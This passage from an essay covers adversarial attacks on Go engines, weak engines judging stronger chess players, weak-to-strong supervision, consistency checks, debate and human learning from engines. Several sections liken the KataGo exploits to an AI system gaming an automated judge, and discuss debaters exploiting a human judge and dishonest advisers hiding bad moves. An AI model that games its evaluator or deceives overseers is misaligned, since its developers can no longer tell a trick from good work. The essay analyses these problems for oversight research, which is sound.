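Pelrine studied the attacker's games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help. On a public Go server, he won more than 90 per cent of his games against a highly ranked KataGo program run by someone outside the team. He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each used 100,000 visits per move.

Pelrine even won after giving KataGo nine extra stones at the start. A professional with that advantage would beat any normal opponent almost every time. When Shin Jin-seo played KataGo in July 2026, he received two extra stones. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that some analysts had thought a top professional might need six. Pelrine was a far weaker player than Shin, but he knew which mistake he was trying to get KataGo to make.

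*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, an online post about the attack, advises players to start filling the liberties of the engine's surrounding stones even if they seem certain to lose the race. The engine will usually respond with small, non-urgent moves elsewhere, as AlphaGo did when it calculated that it was far ahead. The player can ignore most of these and keep filling liberties.

Other players reproduced the attack against several more engines, including FineArt and ELF OpenGo. The attacking program did much worse against engines other than KataGo, winning 6.1 per cent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, because it had trained against KataGo and still predicted KataGo's replies, which these engines often did not play. A person who understood the idea could adapt. Because the engines all misjudge rings, checking a position with a second Go engine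 may not reveal the error.

### Three attempts at a defence

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting a small share of its self-play games, at first 0.08 per cent, from positions with an attack on a ring under way. The original attacker then lost all 50 games against a network from May 2023, even though that network searched only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further against KataGo's newer networks, and it won 47 per cent of games at 4,096 visits with a slightly different version of the same attack.

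*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) tested this defence on later networks. A new attacker beat the December 2023 network in 65 per cent of games at 4,096 visits. The developers added positions from its games to KataGo's training, but another attacker, which built a larger, oblong ring, beat the May 2024 network in 56 per cent of games at 65,536 visits. Comparing these two win rates doesn't show the effect of search, because both the attacker and the network had changed. When the December network's search was increased from 4,096 to 65,536 visits, its attacker's win rate fell from 65 to 27 per cent, according to *Adversarial policies in Go*.

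The developers had trouble teaching KataGo a general rule about rings. Test results posted in the forum thread show that during early retraining, the network overcorrected and began predicting that rings would die even when they should live.

Tseng and colleagues also found a weakness that did not involve rings. In their "gift" attack, KataGo gives up two stones, apparently because it predicts that it can capture one back. The recapture is illegal because it would repeat an earlier whole-board position, and one of the attacker's dead groups comes back to life. The attack won 91 per cent of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, but worked less well against longer searches. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a post about the research, a KataGo developer explained that similar shapes are usually harmless in real games. The network's predictions did not change when the developer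 changed the repetition rule, so it had not learned that the rule mattered there.

For a second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training KataGo against the latest attacker and training the attacker against the improved KataGo. After nine rounds, KataGo beat all the earlier attackers, but the ninth still won 42 per cent of games at 65,536 visits. The researchers trained another attacker outside these rounds, with less than 5 per cent of the computing power used to train the engine it attacked. It won 81 per cent of games at 512 visits but only 4 per cent at 4,096.

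The third defence was a different kind of network. KataGo's network was convolutional, so it mostly combined information from neighbouring points, which might have made large rings hard to recognise. The researchers trained a new engine with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The engine won two of three games against professionals, but an attacker adapted to it won 78 per cent of games at 65,536 visits, again by capturing a ring.

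The table shows the attacks that captured rings after each defence.

| Defence | KataGo's or the new engine's search | Won by the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, May 2023 | 4,096 visits | 47% |
| The same, December 2023 | 4,096 visits | 65% |
| The same, May 2024 | 65,536 visits | 56% |
| Nine rounds, final attacker | 65,536 visits | 42% |
| Nine rounds, separate attacker | 512 visits | 81% |
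| Transformer network | 65,536 visits | 78% |

The transformer result makes the convolutional design an unlikely cause, though Tseng and colleagues do not rule out that a deeper transformer would do better. They suspect the cause is self-play. An engine that plays only copies of itself rarely builds a ring and then attacks it, so it gets little practice at judging one. The KataGo developer adds that rings come in a huge number of varieties, differing in size, eyes, liberties and surrounding groups. A defence has to cover all of them, because an attacker can exploit any variety that KataGo misjudges.

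Training against a known attack takes little computing power, and it makes the next attack harder to find. Over the nine rounds, the researchers used 18 times as much computing power to train attackers as to train KataGo to resist them. They think training against a much larger and more varied set of attacks might produce an engine that withstands them, but nobody had built one.

### KataGo's resistance in 2026

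In Go Magic's March 2026 interview, *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu said KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the ring positions it used to get wrong. But he called the underlying problem "still unsolved", because some unusual combinations of a large ring and the groups around it will still mislead the network. He said people can often grasp the idea after a few examples, while the network needs many variations.

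KataGo has become stronger since the published attacks. KataGo's update log announces powerful new networks in March and April 2026, and AI Sensei's *Transformers are here* reports that the analysis service now uses a KataGo transformer that misreads fewer complicated fights. Neither source gives results against attackers trained to beat the new networks. The log's ratings come from games between KataGo networks, so a higher rating doesn't show that an engine is harder to exploit. The earlier transformer experiment is also a reason not to assume the new design solves the problem.

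In August 2026, Ke Jie said in a livestream that people can now beat the best Go engines by pretending to be hopeless players, even when giving nine stones, according to ifeng's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026). He was probably describing this kind of attack. His remarks are weak evidence about the newest networks because the article names AlphaGo, which DeepMind retired in 2017, but doesn't say which current engine or version he meant. It also quotes him as saying he would certainly have beaten AlphaGo if he had known the trick, which nobody can test.

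### Ordinary play and play aimed at the judge

KataGo's victories over people were good evidence that it usually judges positions better than they do, but poor evidence about positions an opponent chose because KataGo misjudges them. Suppose, for illustration, that a dangerous ring appears in one ordinary game in 10,000. A professional who reviewed 1,000 games with KataGo would have about a 10 per cent chance of seeing one, whereas the attacker produces one in nearly every game. This may be why, as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody exploited the error during the three years that players had been using KataGo.

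The attacks arguably matter little to a professional reviewing a game. Both players chose their moves to beat each other, not to mislead KataGo, and the resulting positions resemble the ones it learned from. Its evaluations of them are as reliable as they were before the attack became known. They can still be wrong, as the tests on solved endgames showed, but no opponent is steering the game towards the errors. If a ring appears, the player can count its liberties by hand, or remove a stone to break the ring and see whether KataGo's evaluation changes more than it should.

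Training an AI system against an automated judge is more like the attack than the review. Training reinforces the kinds of answer that the judge scores highly, including any bad ones it overrates, even if nobody set out to fool it. This is another example of Goodhart's law, and it can happen even if the judge is excellent on ordinary work.

The comparison is inexact because the attacker started from random play and could query KataGo to see how it would reply, while an AI system may start with competent work and improve in legitimate ways before it finds an error in the judge. Developers can also retrain the judge as they go. KataGo's defences suggest that retraining would stop known tricks and make new ones harder to find, but not that it would stop them all.

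The AI system's developers would find exploits harder to detect. The attacker was rewarded for winning under the rules of Go, so KataGo's mistake became obvious when the attacker captured the ring of stones. When the reward is the judge's own score, a successful trick looks the same as good work, and the developers need other evidence of quality to tell them apart.

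## Judging without a stronger engine

A grandmaster can use Stockfish to check a doubtful move, but there is no stronger engine to check Stockfish's own moves. Developers will face the same problem with any AI system that outperforms every checker they trust. A weaker judge can still help, though it is much better at ranking players than at assessing a single move.

### Ranking world champions with Crafty

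Guid and Bratko, in *Computer Analysis of Chess Champions*, compared the fourteen world champions from Wilhelm Steinitz to Vladimir Kramnik. Their judge was Crafty, a free engine with a rating of about 2620, probably weaker than several of the champions. It analysed more than 37,000 positions from title matches, starting at move 12 of each game and searching 12 half-moves deep, or 13 in endgames. The researchers compared Crafty's evaluation of the champion's move with its evaluation of its own first choice, and averaged the differences:

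mean loss = sum of |best evaluation − evaluation of move played| / number of moves

They left out moves where both evaluations were more than two pawns from zero. A player who is clearly winning often chooses a safe move over the best one, and a player who is losing may set a trap.

José Raúl Capablanca had the lowest mean loss, 0.101 pawns per move, followed by Kramnik with 0.106, Anatoly Karpov with 0.128 and Garry Kasparov with 0.129. Steinitz had the highest, 0.230. Capablanca also had the simplest positions, judging by how often Crafty's first choice changed as it searched deeper and how much better each new choice was than the next-best move. When the researchers estimated how each player would have done in equally complex positions, Kramnik moved ahead of Capablanca.

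Guid and Bratko support their method by reporting a correlation of 0.89 between the result of a game and the difference between the two players' mean losses. But if Crafty rates a game as equal at move 12 and later as winning for White, Black must have lost more than White by Crafty's own count. The high correlation therefore shows mainly that Crafty can recognise a winning position once the advantage is large.

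### Whether a weak judge can rank stronger players

Riis (2006), in *Computer analysis of world champions*, argued that the method measures how closely a champion played like Crafty. By definition, Crafty would have a perfect score, and engines much stronger than Crafty might come out in reverse order of strength. He also found that Crafty marked down some brilliant moves. It counted Bobby Fischer's rook sacrifice against Bent Larsen as an error of 0.41 pawns, though it was the only clear way to win. It counted Kasparov's crushing bishop move against Nigel Short as an error of more than two pawns, and the move was not among its top twenty choices. *Chess Performance Benchmarking* makes the same general criticism, that the average measures a player's distance from the engine rather than the player's errors.

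In a separate letter, Guid and Bratko answered other readers, who thought Crafty was too weak to judge stronger players. They used a simple model. Suppose that each position has one best move and n inferior ones, that a player finds the best move with probability p, and that the engine finds it with probability c. If their mistakes are independent and spread evenly over the inferior moves, the engine will agree with the player's move with probability

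p′ = p × c + (1 − p) × (1 − c) / n

The first term covers positions where the player and the engine both find the best move, and the second covers those where they make the same mistake. With c = 0.7 and n = 10, players who are right 90, 80 and 70 per cent of the time agree with the engine 63.3, 56.6 and 49.9 per cent of the time. These agreement rates understate the players' accuracy but still rank them correctly, even though the engine is no better than the weakest player.

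In this model, p′ rises with p whenever c is greater than 1/(n + 1), which is the success rate of guessing at random. An engine that finds the best of eleven moves 10 per cent of the time would therefore rank the players correctly, given enough positions. A weaker judge needs more positions because it narrows the gaps between the players' scores. A perfect judge would need about 200 positions from each of the first two players to have an 80 per cent chance of separating them at the usual level of confidence, and the engine in the earlier example would need about 830.

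The model assumes that mistakes are independent, and Riis's examples give reason to doubt this. Crafty would top its own list because its mistakes coincide with its own, while a champion who often plays moves too deep for Crafty would be ranked too low. Suppose that Crafty is right in 70 per cent of the second player's positions but only 55 per cent of the best player's, because they are harder. The best player's agreement with Crafty then falls to 50 per cent, below the second player's 56.6. Crafty can be inaccurate and still rank the players correctly, but only if it is about equally inaccurate for all of them.

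Guid, Pérez and Bratko (2007), in *How Trustworthy is Crafty's Analysis of Chess Champions?*, tested this by repeating the analysis at every depth from 2 to 12 half-moves. Crafty's judgments of individual positions changed a great deal. In a position from the 1961 match between Mikhail Botvinnik and Mikhail Tal, its evaluation went from −1.46 at depth 2 to −0.07 at depth 12, and its first choice changed five times. The knight move Tal played, in a game he later won, became the first choice only at depth 12.

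The ranking changed much less. Capablanca and Kramnik stayed at the top and Max Euwe and Steinitz at the bottom, even with searches of two or three half-moves. When the researchers drew 100 random samples of 500 positions from each player, Capablanca had the best average in 96 of them. Compared with depth 12, shallower searches changed every champion's score by about the same amount, as they should if Crafty is equally inaccurate for all of them. But because the comparison uses Crafty's own depth-12 search as the standard, it cannot reveal a style that Crafty undervalues at every depth.

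A different engine is a better test of that. Guid and Bratko, in *Using Heuristic-Search Based Engines for Estimating Human Skill at Chess*, repeated the ranking with Rybka 3, one of the strongest engines of its time. The top two and bottom two stayed where they were. But Kasparov now ranked above Karpov at nearly every depth, whereas Crafty had put Karpov ahead at all of them, and Fischer did significantly better. Riis was therefore probably right that Crafty treated some champions unfairly, but the unfairness was too small to affect the large differences. (The computer scientist Jean-Marc Alliot later evaluated 26,000 games by world champions with Stockfish on a supercomputer, according to ChessBase's *Ranking chess players according to the quality of their moves*. That avoids the problem of a weak judge by using a strong one.)

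A ranking of players can be accurate even if the engine misjudges some moves, because each move has little effect on a player's average. If Crafty wrongly scores a champion's brilliant move as a two-pawn error, the champion's average error over 2,000 moves rises by only 0.001 pawns. But averaging doesn't help someone who wants to know whether that particular move was good.

### Training a strong model on a weaker model's answers

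A player who wanted a perfect score from Crafty could get one by copying its moves, including the bad ones. The champions weren't trying to do that, but a strong AI system trained on a weaker judge's answers might learn to copy them, mistakes included.

Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), with chess puzzles as one of the tasks. They trained a small language model on correct solutions and had it answer new puzzles, some of them wrongly. They then trained a larger model on those answers. The hope was that the larger model already knew enough chess to work out what the task was without learning the smaller model's mistakes. The researchers also trained the larger model on correct solutions, to see how well it could do, and calculated

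share of the gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

where each term is a success rate on new puzzles. If the teacher solves 40 per cent, the student 50 per cent and the model trained on correct solutions 80 per cent, the student has recovered a quarter of the gap.

In the chess tests, students with the smallest teachers recovered almost none of the gap, but students close in size to their teachers could recover more than 40 per cent. With the same teacher, larger students recovered a smaller share than smaller ones, which is discouraging for anyone hoping to supervise systems far beyond human ability. Training in stages helped, with each model teaching a slightly larger one. These were language models from 2023, and the researchers could measure the gap only because they knew the correct solutions.

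A later experiment had better results with many weak teachers. In *Transcendence*, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a network to predict moves from games between human players rated no higher than 1000. It played at a rating of about 1500 when it consistently chose the move it gave the highest probability. Weak players make different mistakes, so the most common move in a position is often better than a typical player's choice. A network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them, and the researchers found less variety in its training games. As with the rankings, errors cancel only if they differ, so a network trained by a single teacher will learn any mistake that teacher always makes.

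### Consistency checks

Checking whether an engine evaluates equivalent positions consistently doesn't require a stronger engine. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) tested Leela and Stockfish by comparing each engine's evaluations of pairs of positions that should have the same value.

The researchers used four checks to test whether an engine's evaluations are consistent. The first swaps the colours and mirrors the board, which should not change the evaluation for the player to move. The second plays the only legal move in a position, which cannot change the position's value. The third plays the engine's recommended move, which should leave its evaluation nearly unchanged. The fourth rotates or reflects a board without pawns or castling, which should not change the evaluation because direction doesn't matter in such positions.

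The first three checks used up to 400,000 middlegame positions from master games, and the fourth used 200,000 artificial positions. Leela ran 400 simulations per position. Stockfish 15.1 searched 81,000 positions, which made the two engines about equally strong. The table shows how often the two evaluations differed by more than 5 or 25 percentage points of expected score.

| Check | Leela, over 5 | Leela, over 25 | Stockfish, over 5 | Stockfish, over 25 |
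|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirrored position | 0.07% | under 0.01% | 15.3% | 0.9% |
| Forced move | 0.4% | 0.01% | 7.3% | 0.8% |
| Recommended move | 2.6% | 0.03% | 15.8% | 1.1% |
| Rotated or reflected board | 6.1% | 0.09% | 5.6% | 1.8% |

The two engines' rates are not directly comparable. Stockfish's conversion from pawns to probabilities gives near-certain wins and losses much sooner than Leela does, which exaggerates Stockfish's differences.

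Large failures were rare, but in one position from a master game, Leela recommended a rook move for Black and estimated Black's chance of winning at 68 per cent. After the researchers played the move, the estimate fell to zero because White could now force checkmate.

One chess player objected online that Leela had searched too little for the results to apply to a superhuman engine. On his own computer, Leela found the winning move in both versions of one mirrored example after about 12,000 simulations, which took a few seconds. The researchers replied that an outside test had rated an earlier version of Leela at about 3000 with only 100 simulations. The player then accepted that Leela had almost certainly been superhuman with several hundred simulations.

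He was still right that people who analyse games usually let Leela search much longer. When Fluri and colleagues increased the search from 400 to 3,200 simulations, the recommended-move check failed between 3 and 6.6 times less often, depending on the size of the difference. The published rates therefore probably overstate how often a user who allows a longer search would see a contradiction.

Failure rates from random samples may understate the problem if someone is looking for failures. The researchers used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly altered and combined the positions that produced the largest differences. With Leela at 1,600 simulations, it found up to nine times as many large failures as random sampling did. The attacks on KataGo showed that a low error rate on ordinary positions is weak evidence of a low error rate on positions chosen to cause errors.

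Only solved positions can show that an evaluation is correct, and an engine can pass all four of these checks and still be wrong. An engine that evaluated every position as 0.00 would pass them all. A programmer could also make any engine pass the mirror check by always presenting the board from White's side, which would not make its evaluations more accurate. Leela's low failure rate on that check may be partly due to something similar, since it scores every position from the point of view of the player to move. Mirroring a fortress also would not reveal an engine's mistake if it counted the useless bishops as an advantage on both boards.

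Consistency checks do have the advantage of working without a final score. Fluri and colleagues also asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's best language model, to forecast events. Its probabilities that an event would and would not happen should have added up to 100 per cent, but for 10.9 per cent of 175 questions the total was off by more than 20 points. When the researchers told the model to consider both versions of each question before answering, the share fell to 2.9 per cent. Its answers to reworded questions became no more consistent, and if anything slightly less so. A developer who trains a model to pass one check can't assume that it will do better on the others or make better forecasts.

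### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed that two AI systems argue for opposing answers in front of a human judge. In Go, for example, a beginner can't tell whether a move in the middle of a game is good, but two strong players who disagree about it can play on from the position, one defending the move and the other trying to refute it. The beginner can then count the score at the end of the game.

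A single strong player could not prove the point by showing the beginner a winning line, because that player might choose weak replies for the other side. In a debate, the other side's replies come from an opponent who is trying to win. If each side had ten sensible moves at every turn and the game lasted another 100 turns, there would be 10¹⁰⁰ possible lines, but the judge would need to see only one. If both sides play perfectly, the result of that line is the game-theoretic value of the position after the disputed move.

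Irving and colleagues use complexity theory to extend this argument to other questions. A judge with limited time can check a single adviser's proof for problems in the class NP. With two perfect debaters, the same judge could settle any problem in PSPACE, which theorists believe is a much larger class. PSPACE includes the problem of working out who wins many board games of limited length.

Real debaters make mistakes, so the player who loses a line may still have been right about the disputed move. In the earlier example, AlphaGo's win raised the probability that move 37 was good only from 50 to 53 per cent. Two players who debated the move by finishing the game once would produce equally weak evidence. The evidence would be better if the loser could return to a later move they blame for the loss and try something else, though the judge would then have more lines to follow.

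Professionals argued about Lee Sedol's move 78 in much the same way, by testing the reply at L10 and looking for an answer to it. They could not have settled a debate about move 37 this way, because there was no such local fight to test.

Debate also fails if neither side knows the refutation. If two copies of KataGo had debated whether a large ring of stones was safe, the copy arguing that it was safe would probably have won, because the other would not have tried to fill the ring's liberties. The attacking program would have been a better opponent, although it was a much weaker player in general. Training one debater to find the other's mistakes could therefore expose errors that two copies of the same engine share. In Go, the rules would confirm such a refutation, but when a person decides who has won, the same training can also teach the debaters to exploit the judge.

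### Choosing between advisers who may lie

A group of chess players tried a more informal version of this with people. *Deception Chess* describes the first game, in which a player called Alex faced the engine Komodo 12 on Chess.com with three advisers. One was honest, and the other two were trying to make him lose. Someone else had assigned the roles at random and told only the advisers.

Alex could not follow the majority, since the two dishonest advisers could outvote the honest one. The advisers could explain their recommendations. But before the experiments, one participant in the online discussion worried that strong players would justify their moves with variations that a casual player couldn't follow. The honest adviser would then have no clear advantage, because a false variation can look as convincing as a true one. Playing each line out would help, as in a debate, but the player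 has limited time and must choose a move before seeing the end of the game.

A single game can't show how well people detect bad advice, because the result also depends on how strong the player is without help and how strong the opponent is. The same player would have to play several games alone and several with only an honest adviser for comparison. Another participant suggested starting without any deception. A player would receive recommendations from two engines of different strength and try to work out which to trust, without being told which was stronger. If people can't do that, they are unlikely to spot a strong adviser who is hiding a bad move among good ones.

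Such an adviser needs to recommend very few bad moves to make the player lose. Suppose that all three advisers recommend good moves for most of a 40-move game, but that in three positions the dishonest ones recommend a move that loses. If the player has an 80 per cent chance of identifying the honest advice in each of these positions, the chance of getting all three right is 0.8³, or about 51 per cent. The player would choose a good move more than 98 per cent of the time and still lose about half the games.

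## Learning from the verdict: what players have and have not understood

A player who follows the right adviser can accept the verdict that a move is good, and copy the move when the position comes up again, without knowing why it is good. Understanding the move means knowing what makes it good, well enough to tell when a change in the position would make it bad.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, describe a chess position that shows the difference between copying a move and understanding it. White's natural move puts a bishop on e3. AlphaZero puts it on g5, where Black can chase it back to e3 by advancing a pawn to h6. The pawn's advance weakens the defence of Black's king, so a few moves later White can give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still stand better. If the pawn has not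 moved, the same sacrifice loses. A player who copies the bishop move without knowing why the pawn's advance matters will sooner or later play it where it achieves nothing.

### How to question an engine

Engines don't give reasons in words, so players have to find them by trying alternatives. In this position, a player could start with the natural bishop move and follow the engine's replies to the sacrifice. The player would then go back, play AlphaZero's move, reach the same sacrifice and compare the two positions, which differ only in the pawn. Moving that pawn and re-evaluating the position confirms its importance, much as Monroe and Chalmers removed a pawn to find out why a network rated a rook trap highly.

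In the interview with Lantz, the Go teacher Nate Morse describes a similar routine with KataGo. He predicts that a different move will raise the score by half a point, then tries it. If the score falls by three points instead, he works out why and adjusts his theory. Someone who looks at the engine's choice first has no prediction to test. Morse thinks the worst way to see Go is as an answer sheet. He finds that weaker players are now far too confident that a move is right once KataGo agrees with it.

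In *Reviewing Lee Sedol's commented games with KataGo*, Fairbairn, Kirby and other amateurs discuss what the engine adds to a professional's own commentary. Kirby argues that the thinking behind a move is worth more than knowing the "blue move", the engine's first choice. Another participant admits that he doesn't understand KataGo's assessment of an early move. He concludes from its numbers that the alternative has no benefit, but learns nothing he could use in a different position.

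### Better opening moves in professional Go

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *How Does AI Improve Human Decision-Making?*, measured how professional play changed after February 2017, when Leela, a strong engine and the forerunner of Leela Zero, became publicly available. They analysed 750,990 moves from 25,033 games that 1,242 professionals played between 2015 and 2019. For each move, they compared Leela Zero's win rate for the professional's move with its win rate for the move it would have chosen.

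Before the release, the professionals' moves were on average 2.47 percentage points worse than Leela Zero's. Afterwards, the gap was about 0.76 points smaller, or about 30 per cent. Each player makes 15 of the first 30 moves, so a player's total loss over those moves fell from about 37 points to 26. Players made fewer large errors, and the worst mistake in a game shrank by 4 to 7 points.

The improvement was greatest early in the game. The main results cover only the first 30 moves. The researchers got similar results for the first 40, 50 and 60 moves, but those averages include the first 30, so they don't show that later moves improved.

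Players under 28 gained 0.21 to 0.27 points more than older ones. Across three age groups, those under 20 gained the most and those over 30 the least. The researchers suggest that younger players are more open to new technology and better able to use it.

The timing makes it unlikely that an existing trend was the main cause of the professionals' improvement. Move quality rose by 0.007 points per quarter before the release and about 17 times as fast after it. Chinese and South Korean players also improved by 0.23 to 0.32 points more than players in Japan, where there was less interest in engines. The Japanese players were using engines too, so this comparison probably understates the effect of engines.

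The review *Computers and chess masters* describes a natural experiment that supports the same conclusion. Go players serving in the Korean army, who had no access to an open-source engine, did not improve significantly, while their peers did. This is good evidence that access to engines caused the gains, but players could have improved by copying the engines' moves without understanding them.

### New moves and memorised ones

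Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, tried to distinguish copying from better judgement. They used KataGo to grade 5.8 million moves from the first 60 moves of professional games played between 1950 and 2021. The grade is 100 minus the win rate lost, so a move with a win rate three percentage points below that of KataGo's choice scores 97. Average quality hardly changed for 66 years and then rose sharply after 2016.

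The researchers also identified the first move in each game that made its sequence of moves differ from every earlier game in their database. These novel moves began to come earlier and got better. Before strong engines, a novel move was on average 0.61 points worse than other moves. Afterwards, novel moves improved by 1.11 points and other moves by 0.60, which almost closed the gap.

Each game has only one novel move among the 60. If the other 59 each improved by 0.60 points, the novel moves directly account for only about 3 per cent of the total gain. They may also have led to better positions later, but the researchers leave open whether novelty caused the better play.

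To test whether players had just memorised the engine's moves, the researchers set aside the 40 per cent of moves that matched KataGo's choice. The remaining moves had improved too. Moves 21 to 50 had also improved, although 99 per cent of games had departed from every earlier game by move 21. Players also replied better immediately after an opponent left the engine's recommended line. Finally, the researchers added 600,000 moves from engine games to the database and dated them just before 2016, so that a sequence copied from those games would no longer count as new, but the rise in novelty hardly changed.

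These results make it unlikely that professionals were just replaying long sequences, but they don't exclude memorising in smaller pieces. A player who copies KataGo's second choice, or another engine's first choice, is recorded as differing from KataGo. An opponent may also leave the best line with a common move, to which players have studied the reply. And a whole-board position can be new even when all its corners are familiar.

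*The dual edges of AI* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025) studied nearly 70,000 professional Go games from 2003 to 2021. It defined a standard corner pattern as the first eight alternating moves in one corner. Players had refined these patterns over centuries to give both sides an even result. Within a few years, professionals had abandoned most of the popular ones. The pattern that became most common had almost never appeared before 2017 but soon made up 18.7 per cent of all those played.

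Players also converged on fewer patterns. The four most common had made up 8 to 13 per cent of the total each year, and their share rose to 37 per cent. The sum of the squared shares, a standard measure of concentration, rose from about 0.005 to 0.05, which is equivalent to a drop from 200 equally common patterns to 20.

Whole games can become more novel even as players converge on similar corner patterns. If each of the four corners can take any of twenty patterns, there are 160,000 combinations, even before counting different orders of moves. A professional could therefore reach a new position by move 21 using only patterns learned before the game.

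The strongest players changed most. In 2021, the ten most common patterns made up 66.8 per cent of those played by the top tenth of professionals and 52.6 per cent for the bottom tenth. In the 2025 paper, Choi and colleagues conclude that learning from engines takes great expertise because engines do not explain their choices. That may be right, but the top players may also just copy more because their opponents are better prepared. The data show which patterns players chose, but not whether they knew why.

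*Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that since 2017 human moves have matched those of an engine like AlphaGo Zero much more often, and proposes as an explanation that players are copying the engine's solutions and passing them on.

### When the engine sets the standard

All these measurements of quality rely on the same kind of engine that players were learning from. A player who replaces one move with another that Leela Zero rates higher gets a better grade, whether or not the new move is better. Riis made a similar objection to judging world champions with Crafty. The objection is more serious here because the Go professionals had been practising with Leela Zero and KataGo, whereas the champions had not studied with Crafty.

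If both engines wrongly favoured the same opening moves, professionals who adopted those moves would appear to improve. Using both engines does not remove this risk, since both learned through self-play and both misjudge large rings of stones. Similarly, the flat grades before 2016 may mean that professionals made little progress in those 66 years, or that they made progress KataGo's grades do not measure.

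The shared preferences probably don't explain the whole gain, because engines that beat professionals so heavily are unlikely to be badly wrong about openings on average. In the 2021 paper, Choi and colleagues also found that better early moves led to more wins. Game results don't depend on Leela Zero's evaluations, so the grades measure something real. But this finding does not show how much stronger professionals became as a group.

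Elo ratings can't show whether players improved either, because if all professionals improve equally, their results against one another stay the same. But if Chinese and South Korean players really improved more than Japanese players, they should have scored better against them after 2017 than before. Counting those results would test the improvement without relying on an engine's judgment.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to four grandmasters

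The experiment by Schut and colleagues comes closer to testing understanding, because it asked players to apply an idea in positions they had not seen. The researchers first had to find ideas in AlphaZero that people did not already know. They assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of the network's internal activations, which are the numbers it computes on the way to an evaluation. For each position, they compared the line AlphaZero chose with lines it rejected, and looked for a direction v that satisfied

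v · z(chosen) ≥ v · z(rejected)

at every step, where z stands for the activations. Among the directions that met this condition, they took the one with the smallest sum of absolute values, which favours a concept involving few activations.

Most of these directions were of no use for teaching. The researchers trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on examples of each concept and kept only those it could learn and did not already know, which removed 97.6 per cent of them. They then discarded 27 per cent of the remainder because those concepts did not fit AlphaZero's games better than they fit human games.

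The four grandmasters all held or had held world championship titles. Each received puzzles for three or four concepts, usually four puzzles per concept, and chose a move in each. They then saw AlphaZero's main lines for the same puzzles and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. The researchers never named or described the concepts.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
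|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the players improved from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. The final positions were new, so the players could not have remembered the answers.

But the grandmasters had no control group. When the researchers taught the earlier version of AlphaZero, they also trained a copy on randomly chosen positions from AlphaZero's games, and it learned each concept more slowly, but no grandmaster studied random positions for comparison. The four may have improved because the first round taught them to expect surprising moves. The researchers accept this possibility, though they think such experienced players are less susceptible to it. The second set of puzzles may also have been easier by chance.

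The paper understates the uncertainty in the size of the gain. It reports an average of 0.85 more correct answers per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. But scores rose for eight concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. Since scores change by whole numbers, the standard error must be at least about 0.32. The plausible range is therefore at least as wide as 0.2 to 1.5 more correct answers, and even that range assumes the 13 concepts are independent, although only four people took part.

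The scoring was also limited because it counted only AlphaZero's move as correct. The researchers had selected positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, only 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves. Some of the grandmasters' "wrong" moves may have been just as good, and checking them with a different engine would have helped to find out.

*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, describes how the players reasoned. The grandmaster who had chosen the natural bishop move could explain AlphaZero's alternative after seeing its lines. Once Black's pawn is on h6, Black's planned advance on that side is weaker, and White's pawns have a target. This player's score on that concept rose from zero to two out of four.

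Another grandmaster found AlphaZero's pawn advance in the first round but missed a queen move that was part of the plan. In the final round, given a new position with the same concept, this player rejected the correct pawn move because of a reply that, by AlphaZero's evaluation, leaves the opponent's rook misplaced. Other players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but chose something else. The chosen move alone can therefore overstate or understate what a player has learned.

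The researchers could not fully say what the examples of a concept had in common. They also kept the teaching simple. They suggested that players might learn more if they could try their own moves and see AlphaZero's replies, as Morse does with KataGo.

### Whether professionals understand the moves they have adopted

Some, including Morse, think engines have taught players something general. He thinks the main lesson for openings was that a player can leave any standard sequence early when another part of the board matters more. Applying this requires judgement about the whole board, so memorising one sequence is not enough. Morse also thinks Shin Jin-seo is the strongest player in history. Shin's two handicap wins against KataGo in July support that view, although a memorised sequence helped him in one of them.

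One exceptional player is weak evidence about the rest. Morse himself believes that the great masters of the past, without any engine training, could nearly match today's other top-50 professionals. If so, engines have raised overall strength less than the improvement in openings suggests.

A Go teacher made the opposing case in a 2026 essay after re-examining the data on professional moves. The teacher found that all the improvement came before move 60, where players can reproduce memorised moves. Professional games often last more than 200 moves. Shin and colleagues had analysed only the first 60 because learning from engines seemed to be concentrated there. The 2025 paper by Choi and colleagues found that professionals now spend less time on standard patterns and more on the rest of the game, which makes the lack of later improvement more striking. The extra time could also explain some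 of the gains between moves 21 and 50.

However, the studies measure move quality by win rate, which may hide some improvement later in the game. If better openings keep games closer, each lost point lowers the win rate more. Players could then lose fewer points in the middle of the game while their moves lower the win rate as much as before. Repeating the analysis with KataGo's score lead would show whether this has happened.

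Morse thinks that Shin Jin-seo calculated better than KataGo in their match but was much worse at judging the positions he reached. If that is true of other leading professionals, another possible explanation is that they have less to learn from an engine about local fights, which they can often read out, than about openings, which depend more on judgement.

The teacher also argues that people mistake recognising a good move for being able to find it. At the teacher's online school, perhaps half the students had used an engine during at least one practice game, although the games had no prizes or ratings. Many felt they were still making their own decisions. A move seemed natural once the engine had shown it to them, much as a student can follow every step of a proof without being able to produce one.

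These were amateurs who consulted an engine during play, so their experience is limited evidence about professionals, who choose their own moves and review them afterwards. But anyone who looks at the engine's answer before forming an opinion can make the same mistake, as Morse also warns.

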